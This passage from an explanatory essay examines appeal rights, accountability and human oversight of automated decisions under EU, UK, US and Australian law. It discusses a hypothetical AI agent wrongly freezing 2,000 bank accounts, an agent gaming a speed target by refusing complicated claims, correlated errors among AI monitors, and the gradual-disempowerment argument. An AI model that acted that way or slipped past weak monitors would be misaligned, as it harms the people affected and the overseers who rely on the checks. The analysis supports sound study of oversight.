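Once Article 14 applies, it will be more specific than the GDPR about what overseers need. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires that the system let them interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires organisations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for addressing automation bias mainly through duties on developers rather than on the organisations that use the systems.

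Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 will add. It applies only if EU law does not already provide the same right, and an essay published by AlgoSoc argues that it remains secondary to the GDPR. But *Article 86*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an AI system's output, not only those based solely on it. It could therefore help people whose caseworker or loan officer followed an AI recommendation, where Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply.

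The consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations to help people complain. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that organisations explain significant decisions without being asked, and give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain. Someone who learns that nobody effectively oversaw the system could complain to the authority that enforces the Act. The authority could act against the system but could not award Ana housing benefit.

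The AI Act may not apply to Ana's case, although the GDPR would still protect her. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and a program that divides a yearly total by twelve probably fits that description.

### The UK's right of challenge

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards" rather than a prohibition with exceptions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

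The UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) allows an organisation to fully automate a significant decision if it tells people about the decision and lets them make their case, obtain human review and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. An agency could therefore automate an ordinary housing benefit claim more easily than a disability claim.

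A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". This wording makes it harder to avoid the rules by adding a person who only clicks "approve". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, points out that human review before a decision can take a case outside the rules, while review afterwards is one of the safeguards the rules require. If an agency treats a quick glance as meaningful review, people get no real check before the decision and lose the right to one afterwards.

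The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. An ICO impact assessment (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can further define "meaningful human involvement" by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and could make the test stricter or looser.

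### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat many benefits that people already receive as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments, because the person might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold a full hearing later, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need and the decisions relied largely on medical documents.

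*Mathews* also established the test that courts still use to decide how much procedure the government owes. They weigh three factors:

- how much the decision matters to the person;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Suppose a state pays for 30 hours of home care a week for Daniel, who cannot dress or wash by himself. New software cuts his care to 18 hours, and he can get a hearing six months after the cut. His lawyer argues that a nurse should phone each person before their care is cut.

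Daniel's interest is strong because he cannot afford to replace the care, and a later payment would not undo a fall in the bathroom. To assess the risk of error, suppose 10% of the software's 4,000 cuts a year are wrong and nurses would catch 70% of those. The calls would then prevent 280 of 400 wrongful cuts. At $60 each, 4,000 calls would cost the state $240,000, or about $860 per wrongful cut prevented. Daniel is losing 12 hours of care a week, which at $25 an hour comes to $7,800 over six months. On these figures, he has a good case for requiring the call.

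If only 0.2% of the cuts were wrong, the calls would prevent between five and six wrongful cuts, at a cost of about $43,000 each. A court would then be more likely to accept a later hearing. Courts do not usually calculate this precisely, but the example shows how much the outcome depends on the error rate, which often only the state has the data to measure. The Supreme Court also designs procedures for typical cases rather than rare exceptions, which disadvantages someone with an unusual file like Ana's.

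Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and at first withheld it as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The judge could look beyond individual hearings because the claimants had sued as a group and obtained the data.

Private lenders do not owe applicants constitutional due process, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender that refuses an application to notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to the name of the agency that supplied it, a free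 copy and the chance to dispute errors.

If a stranger's unpaid debt appeared in Ana's file, these rules could help her find it sooner than the EU's right of access would, because the lender must contact her without waiting for her to ask. If she disputed the debt, the credit agency would normally have 30 days to investigate. But even if the agency deleted it, the lender would not have to have a person review her application, so she might have to apply again.

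### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's reforms have improved tribunal review more than initial decision-making. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose rulings against Robodebt debts had not changed the scheme. The new tribunal can decide a case afresh and substitute its own decision. In line with one of the royal commission's recommendations, it must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for government policy or administration.

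From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate, fully or in large part, and what kinds of personal information they use. These policies will disclose that automation exists, but a person who receives a debt notice will not get an explanation of that debt. The government consulted on a general framework for its own automated decisions in late 2024 and early 2025 but had not adopted one by March 2026.

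### How many errors does an appeal repair?

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 5,000 are wrong. If 10% of the people wronged appeal and 60% of those win, appeals correct 300 of the 5,000 errors, or 6%, and the other 4,700 people are left with a wrong decision.

The table shows what happens if the agency improves one part of the system at a time.

| Change | Errors repaired | Share of all errors |
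|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 6% |
| 90% of the wronged people who appeal win | 450 | 9% |
| 20% of the people wronged appeal | 600 | 12% |
| Both of these changes | 900 | 18% |
| One fault caused 2,000 of the errors, and the agency corrects them all after someone wins | 2,180 | 44% |

In real benefit systems, too, appeals are rare but often succeed. UK officials decide claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Government figures since 2013 show that claimants appealed somewhat under a tenth of initial decisions and won around two-thirds of the hearings, so tribunals overturned roughly one in 25 of all initial decisions. Nobody knows how many of the decisions that claimants accepted were also wrong, so the share of errors that tribunals corrected is unknown.

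The two sides in *Mathews* used reversal rates to reach opposite conclusions. Claimants won 58.6% of appeals brought after an internal review, but only 3.3% of decisions were reversed overall. The higher figure is a poor estimate of the total error rate because people with good cases are more likely to appeal, and the lower one leaves out errors that nobody challenged.

### What makes an appeal useful

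People need notice first, because they cannot challenge a decision they do not know about. Ana's letter should tell her that software made the decision, where to appeal and by when. It should also give reasons that include the data and the calculation, since seeing the €16,800 figure would help her more than a page of legal references.

An appeal may also come too late unless it suspends the decision. In Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, recipients can generally keep their existing benefits if they request a hearing before a cut takes effect, although the state may reclaim the money if they lose. Such a rule would help Daniel keep his 30 hours of care, but Ana would need a provisional payment, because suspending the refusal of a new claim does not pay her anything.

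The body that hears the appeal should be able to establish the facts and make a new decision. A tribunal with this power can look at Ana's payslips, find that the €6,000 was back pay and award the benefit. A court that can only cancel an unlawful decision may have to send the claim back to the agency, whose software could make the same mistake again. Article 22 guarantees human review but not an appeal. A person can also go to a data protection authority or a court, but this can be slow. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018, and the EU court ruled in December 2023.

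Correcting similar cases makes by far the largest difference in the table, but neither the GDPR nor the UK rules on automated decisions expressly require it. Once Ana wins, her agency could search for other claimants whose yearly total is much more than twelve times their usual monthly pay, and reopen their claims without waiting for appeals. The law could require such a search whenever a tribunal finds a fault in a program's rules or data.

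### A right to a human decision or to a good machine?

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that individual hearings alone cannot control automated government. In Colorado, for example, programmers translating the law into code put more than 900 incorrect rules into a benefits system. Citron proposed that agencies record how the software reached each decision, publish and test its rules, and train hearing officers to recognise automation bias. Officers who relied on the computer would have to explain why.

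Citron also argued that courts should apply the *Mathews* test differently to software. Hiring an expert to examine the code may cost far too much for one claimant's case, but finding a fault can help everyone the system affects. For example, a $50,000 examination that finds a fault affecting 2,000 people costs $25 per person.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on other people. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right. Instead, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, that would also address due process, privacy and discrimination.

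A system is calibrated if the probabilities it estimates match how often the events happen. If it gives 1,000 people a 20% chance of missing a court date, about 200 of them should miss it. The case for Huq's approach is strongest where people make bad decisions. If caseworkers get 5% of claims wrong and software gets 2% wrong, a right to a caseworker's decision would leave more people with the wrong result.

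But a low average error rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose the software makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 claims, or 2%, and all of them affect a group of 4,000 people with back pay. Half of that group would get a wrong decision, compared with 5% if caseworkers decided. Tests by age, sex or ethnicity might not reveal the problem, and the agency would test for back pay only if someone thought of it. A claimant who can contest the decision may point out the problem immediately.

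Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that individuals should have rights to contest decisions alongside regulation of the whole system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment, and that a machine cannot be. Their argument does not depend on how accurate machines are, and it fits a criminal trial much better than the calculation of a tax bill.

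Both sides can get much of what they want if software makes the first decision and a person hears the appeal. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 people appeal, including the 500 with wrong decisions, and each appeal takes two hours. The appeals would take 4,000 hours, compared with almost 17,000 hours for a ten-minute check of every case. But appeals would correct only 6% of the errors, so the agency would also need the tests that Citron and Huq want.

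A single claimant would struggle to enforce Huq's right. Ana can prove from her payslips that she was wrongly refused, but she cannot show that the system is badly calibrated without results from thousands of other people. She would need a regulator, a group lawsuit or a law that makes the agency publish its error rates.

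## Who answers for a decision that no person made?

An organisation can answer for a decision its software made if the law treats that decision as the organisation's own. It is harder to find an individual who should answer, or to get a proper explanation of what went wrong. An appeal can change the decision without establishing who was responsible or why it happened.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can report it to a parliament that can. Publishing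 information alone is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

### Two thousand frozen accounts

Suppose a UK bank lets an AI agent freeze accounts for suspected fraud without human approval. On Wednesday the supplier of the agent's language model updates the model. On Thursday the bank's data team changes the label on wages from one large employer. On Friday, which is payday, the agent mistakes the wages for stolen money and freezes 2,000 employees' accounts within an hour.

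In the spring, the head of fraud removed the agent's limit of 50 freezes an hour to clear a backlog. The analyst on duty sees the freezes and assumes they are a response to a real attack. She has a kill switch, but using it would also delay other customers' payments. Industry members raised this danger in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Staff unlock the accounts on Monday. By then the customers have lost an average of £80 each in late fees and missed bookings, or £160,000 in total.

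Much of Bovens's accountability relationship still applies here. The bank is the actor, and an ombudsman, a regulator or a court can question and judge it. The agent can generate a justification, but it cannot take the bank's place because a fine or a dismissal would mean nothing to it.

Explaining the decision is harder. The bank can list the accounts that the agent froze, but it may not know why the agent mistook wages for stolen money, and the reasons the agent gives may be wrong. A regulator will then struggle to judge whether the bank was careless. A fixed rule like Robodebt's avoids this problem. It is also hard to hold individuals responsible, because nobody at the bank decided to freeze these accounts.

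### Why nobody seems responsible

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) gives the example of the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to blame individuals. The commission wrote in its report that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson objects that reformers could not tell from this which jobs to redesign. Blaming only the organisation doesn't help either, because it treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

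Machines that learn raise a different problem. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody fully controls a machine that changes its own rules while running. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and some errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

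This asks for too much foresight. The manufacturer could not predict that this executive would wait, but it could predict that someone would, and could have programmed the lift to answer every call within five minutes. Thompson similarly argues that managers should anticipate common kinds of failure even if they cannot foresee the particular one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish Matthias's gap, which concerns blame, from three others: people may be unable to explain their own decisions to each other, officials may be unable to explain theirs to the public, and engineers may not see preventing harm as their job. Better explanations could close some of these gaps even where nobody deserves blame.

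Sometimes people blame the wrong person, or only one of several who are responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking down before the crash, but she had not designed the software or disabled the safety features.

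Elish does not think people blame the operator after every accident. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the case, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. The analyst at the invented bank is easier to blame because she was watching and had a switch.

An organisation may be unable to answer for a system's decisions if the vendor is secretive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors that could not or would not say why their welfare benefit systems had failed in some US states. Banks have a similar problem with AI. Members of the Bank of England's consortium reported that firms may see little of how a supplier designs or changes its model, and that suppliers often give short notice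 of updates.

### How the remedies work

Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands is to name a responsible person in advance. An overseer with a clear duty to monitor the system can be held to that duty, even if a failure has many causes. The UK has done this for banks since 2016 through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager, but must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

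The regime can apply to failures that involve outside suppliers. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank managed its main supplier properly. In the United States, judicial immunity protects a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it from any comparable penalty.

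Liability without proof of fault is simpler for victims, who have to show that the system caused their loss but not that anyone was careless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that this kind of liability needs only a simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. States can accept it too, as France does when it compensates people harmed by compulsory vaccinations without asking them to prove fault.

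The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends no-fault liability to software makers for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as late fees. A bank could also compensate victims quickly without investigating the cause, so they may never learn what went wrong.

The law could make automated decisions easier to explain by requiring suppliers to announce updates in advance, share their test results, keep old versions and open their records to investigators. Regulators or courts could examine trade secrets in confidence, as the EU's top court requires for credit scores. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already gives banks and their regulators the right to audit suppliers that support critical functions. The EU's AI Act adds fewer duties for systems that detect financial fraud, because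 it does not classify them as high-risk.

A decision log records what happened while the system was running. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a chain of records from the source data through the model's inference and recommendation to the action and its effects. The chain would include an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. A useful log would also identify the model version, the limits in force and who last changed them. The bank should store the log where the people under investigation cannot edit it.

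Public registers list the algorithms that an organisation uses. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined the register of a Dutch city with 18 systems in use, including one that helps caseworkers assess welfare claims. They worked with eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and campaign groups. The register states that the caseworker makes the final decision, but does not show the time pressure on caseworkers or how hard it is to disagree with the software. It also states that the city assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights, but not what the assessment found.

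The researchers obtained that assessment and found that the city did not track error rates. The assessment described errors as too marginal to quantify. Eight people discussing one system cannot represent registers in general, but the example shows that a register can look complete and still omit the most important figure. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research in which registers were useful inside organisations, because staff had to find out which algorithms they were using and what the risks were.

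Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose a test of the whole arrangement, including the people and procedures around the software. It has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that the responsible person needs suitable training and a system that lets them act on their responsibility, so the bank would not satisfy tracing by picking a manager's name from a list. Tracking also has a problem, according to Kozlovski, because reasons do not always favour one choice. Suppose freezing 20 accounts would stop one theft but leave 19 innocent customers without money for a weekend. Reasonable people could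 disagree about whether to do it, so the bank has to choose and defend a policy before the agent can follow one.

### Who would answer for the frozen accounts?

Suppose the bank's chief operating officer is the senior manager responsible for the agent, and that every remedy applies to the bank.

| Remedy | Who would answer | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Named senior manager | The chief operating officer, to the regulator | Failing to make sure that staff kept a limit on freezes and tested changes |
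| Liability without proof of fault | The bank, to each customer | The customer's loss, even if the bank was careful |
| Duties on vendors | The model supplier, to the bank and the regulator | Giving too little notice of the update or information about it |
| Decision log | The head of fraud, to the bank's investigators | Removing the limit, which the log would record |
| Public register | The bank, to journalists and consumer groups | Letting an agent freeze accounts without approval, and the error rate it published |
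| Tracking and tracing | Whoever approved the agent, to the regulator, if the law adopted the test | Launching it without a policy on blocking wages or a person who understood it well enough to stop it |

The bank pays the customers directly only under liability without fault. Few people would sue over £80, and if they had to prove carelessness, they might succeed in only one incident in ten. The bank would then expect to pay £16,000 per incident instead of £160,000, and have less reason to restore the limit.

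The chief operating officer could still escape a fine if she had asked for tests and her staff had falsely told her they had run them, because she might then have taken reasonable steps. The regulator would then have to investigate more junior staff, using the log and the supplier's records. The same evidence could protect the analyst by showing that she had no safe way to stop the agent and no information that the freezes were wrong.

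### Are algorithms easier to examine than officials?

Full automation may also make some decisions easier to investigate. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that critics of government algorithms overlook how opaque and error-prone human decisions are. Officials may not know or admit their real reasons, and the war-crimes experiment suggested that this is true of judges.

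Software is also easier to retest than a person. At the invented bank, investigators could run Friday's payments through the agent again, with and without each of the two changes. Suppose they got these results.

| Wrongly frozen accounts | Old wage label | New wage label |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 30 |
| Updated model | 6 | 2,000 |

The supplier's update and the data team's label change would each have done little harm alone, so neither group could have found the fault by testing only its own change. Someone at the bank had to test the two together, so the regulator should ask whose job that was. If 20 fraud analysts had frozen the accounts instead, interviewing them would probably not have separated the causes so clearly.

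This advantage depends on what the bank and its supplier have kept. Investigators need the old and new models, the settings and everything the agent looked up on Friday. They also need to repeat each run, because a language model's answers can vary. If the supplier has deleted the old model, investigators cannot complete the top row of the table.

An agent's written explanation is a poor substitute. One member of the Bank of England's consortium suggested that tracking a language model's reasoning could help firms assess how it reached a decision, but Raina and colleagues' warning about stated reasons applies here too.

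Investigators also need the independence and power to act on what they find. Robodebt's calculation was easy to examine, yet the department kept using it for years.

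## How much human supervision would remain, and could it fade?

An agency could supervise ten million automated decisions a year with about ten people if they checked only one file in a hundred. Checking every file would take more than a thousand people. Most proposals for highly automated institutions are much closer to the smaller figure, and even that supervision could shrink without any change in the law.

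### What a thousand reviewers see and ten do not

Suppose an agency's software makes 10 million decisions a year, a review takes ten minutes and a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year. Reviewing every decision would take about 1.67 million hours a year, or the work of about 1,040 employees, while reviewing a random 1% would take about 10 employees.

Suppose also that the software wrongly refuses people with an unusual kind of back pay. This happens in one case in 10,000, so it affects 1,000 people a year. Reviewers recognise 40% of these errors when they open the file.

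| Arrangement | Staff | Affected files that a person opens | Errors recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every decision | 1,040 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Random 1% sample | 10 | About 10 | About 4 |
| Review of the 2% of cases that the software flags | 21 | From none to 1,000 | From none to 400 |
| Monthly totals only | 1 or 2 | None | None |

With full review, each employee checks 9,600 files a year and sees this error about once. Someone who corrects it has no reason to suspect a pattern, so 400 people may get their money while the program keeps making the mistake. The ten auditors find only four cases, but if they compare their findings, the agency can search its records for the same kind of payment and correct all 1,000.

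A sample is much less likely to reveal rarer faults. If the error affected 100 people a year, the auditors would have about a two-in-three chance of recognising none of the cases that year.

Monthly totals would not reveal the error. If the agency refuses a tenth of claims, it sends about 83,000 refusals a month. The fault adds 83 to that number, which typically varies by about 270 through chance alone.

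The agency can improve the sample without hiring anyone. If its auditors checked only refusals, of which there are a million a year, they would open about 100 of the affected files and recognise 40. But they would miss every payment that the agency should not have made.

### Proposals for supervising with few people

In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government back offices decide cases in line with performance targets and pass "only edge cases" to staff. They expect this to cut waiting times and administrative spending sharply. The paper does not cover AI governance or safety in depth. The plan is weakest when an agent wrongly classifies a case as ordinary, as would probably happen with Ana's refusal for income above the limit.

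Reviewing exceptions can also take more staff than it seems. *READY or Not* (2026) measures how much human review a business needs to make an AI agent reliable enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites its comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If each system handled 10 million tasks and each review took ten minutes, the second would need about 308 reviewers and the first 100 more. An agency that compared only the systems' accuracy could easily buy the one that needs more reviewers.

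*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, also favours selective oversight. It leaves open which cases should go to a person, who should review them and how to settle disagreements between reviewers.

Random audits can find errors that the software fails to flag. The EDPS accepts them, and German tax law requires them. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner consider systematic auditing essential for AI agents. From earlier research and interviews with civil servants, they found that public bodies rely on one-off approvals by separate compliance units. But an audit comes after the decision, so it can find an error too late to help someone who has already lost her flat.

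In other plans, people set goals and limits and then watch the results. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a review of the future of AI in retail finance for the FCA, describes five roles for people, from an "operator" who uses AI as a tool to an "observer" who monitors outcomes while AI acts within agreed limits. Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

An observer no longer knows the details of individual cases and relies heavily on the chosen targets. If managers tell an agent to settle 95% of claims within a day but set no limit on wrongful refusals, the agent can meet the target by refusing anything complicated.

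Most working agents still have much less freedom than these plans would give them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk once AI acts autonomously, and that supervision during the event is only really possible through automation. Mills makes a similar proposal for the FCA, whose agents would sort firms' submissions, test their evidence and prepare requests for information. Human supervisors would approve these actions and continue to make decisions about intervention and enforcement themselves.

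The main thing this gives up is independence, because two AI systems may make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two systems both accept a false claim:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each system accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each system accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, 1% of false claims pass both systems. At a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% pass both.

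A common remedy is to use models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, by reading the models' internal activity as they judged true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading that activity, this share rose slightly. An agency would therefore usually gain more by choosing an accurate checker than by choosing one from a different family.

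Adding more AI checkers helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities improve. So although better models make fewer mistakes, another AI may be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

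Different evidence can help more than another opinion. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) studied panels of AI judges that assessed computer code. When a panel split by one vote, the result of running the code could replace one of the majority's votes. This raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6% and required running the code in only 16.2% of cases. Relying on that result alone, without the panel, was more accurate still, at 87.6%. Ana's agency could apply the same idea by asking her employer how much she earned each month.

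An agency can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues do this by giving both systems a claim and its opposite. If both systems agree that Ana earns more than €1,200 a month and that she earns €1,200 or less, both have made a mistake. The check misses the error if both systems consistently but wrongly put her income above €1,200.

### Would institutions still need people?

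All of these arrangements assume that the institution wants to find its mistakes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that automation could weaken that motive, and that people could lose control of institutions without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests to a considerable extent.
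2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI helps them do it more effectively.
5. Losses spread from one area to another, for example when firms turn economic power into political influence.
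6. People could end up unable to influence what happens or even to secure what they need to live.

Firms need workers, and workers influence what firms produce by spending their wages. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) treats purchases as votes and models an economy in which nobody works. Production can still follow what consumers buy, but people without income have no votes. Whether automation weakens people's influence over markets therefore depends largely on who receives the income from it.

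States depend on people for taxes, security and administration. A government funded by income tax has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can object to an unlawful order or leak it. If AI did most of this work, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

The main evidence comes from "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. Such states are often less accountable to their people. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they come first. The comparison is also imperfect because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

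*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to look after people. Such a tax could pay for benefits when wages disappear. But the state still would not need its citizens' work, so people would still need political power to keep the benefits.

Within a single agency, automation could reduce the number of people needed to carry out a harmful policy. If staff spend half an hour on each of 10 million decisions a year, the agency needs about 3,100 caseworkers, any of whom might object. An automated agency might need only a few managers and engineers. Still, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal show that agencies with large staffs can carry out harmful policies for years, so caseworkers are at best a partial safeguard.

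### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole would lose its wealth, because people would still own the companies and computers, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The notes argue that a likelier danger is a few owners and officials gaining enormous power over everyone else. They estimate that the disempowerment of all humans, if AI systems reliably do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as such extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems that don't reliably do what people want.

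This is a strong objection to the sixth step, but it offers little comfort to most people. If an institution ignores Ana, she is no better off when it serves twelve billionaires than when it serves nobody.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human officials can be selfish and incompetent. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That time helps only if people notice the problem and can still correct it.

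*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the disempowerment argument by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people show that people can use this power effectively without having jobs, since governments pay them large pensions although most no longer work. But they live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their example cannot show what would happen if almost nobody worked.

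*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the main force in history. It argues that they include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest, organised resistance and political conflict. The Dutch government's resignation and Australia's repayments to Robodebt victims support this objection. But both came years after the harm began and relied on journalists, lawyers and courts that the agencies did not control.

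### How oversight can weaken under the same rules

Gaube and colleagues consider authority, skill, willingness and coordination necessary for human oversight. A law can grant overseers authority once, but an organisation has to keep maintaining the other three.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more work than people can examine. This can continue for a long time before a failure is visible. Researchers in medicine and aviation have measured the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned of, but the paper does not.

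*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

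In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If office work is similar, caseworkers may remember how to complete a claim but become worse at noticing when the figures make no sense.

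Budget cuts can weaken oversight more directly. If the agency halves its team of ten auditors, the sample falls to 0.5% and the auditors recognise about two of the 1,000 rare errors instead of four. The law stays the same, and the annual report shows half as many detected errors, which managers could mistake for an improvement. Publishing the sample size and the time spent on each file would make the cut easier to see.

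An agency that depends on suppliers may have the authority to change a system but no practical way to do so. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes the UK government's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to improve public services. The government also builds its own tools, but some of these, including one that sorts responses to public consultations, rely on outside models. Reed and colleagues point out that even the supplier may not know how a system will behave in a particular setting. An agency that cannot test an update or switch suppliers may have to accept changes that its staff distrust.

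The last safeguard is the ability to switch the system off, but this is little use if nobody can do the work without it. Ten million decisions a year is 40,000 per working day. If deciding a claim by hand takes half an hour, the ten auditors can decide about 128 a day. After a two-week shutdown, almost 400,000 people would be waiting for a decision, so managers would have a strong reason to keep a faulty system running.

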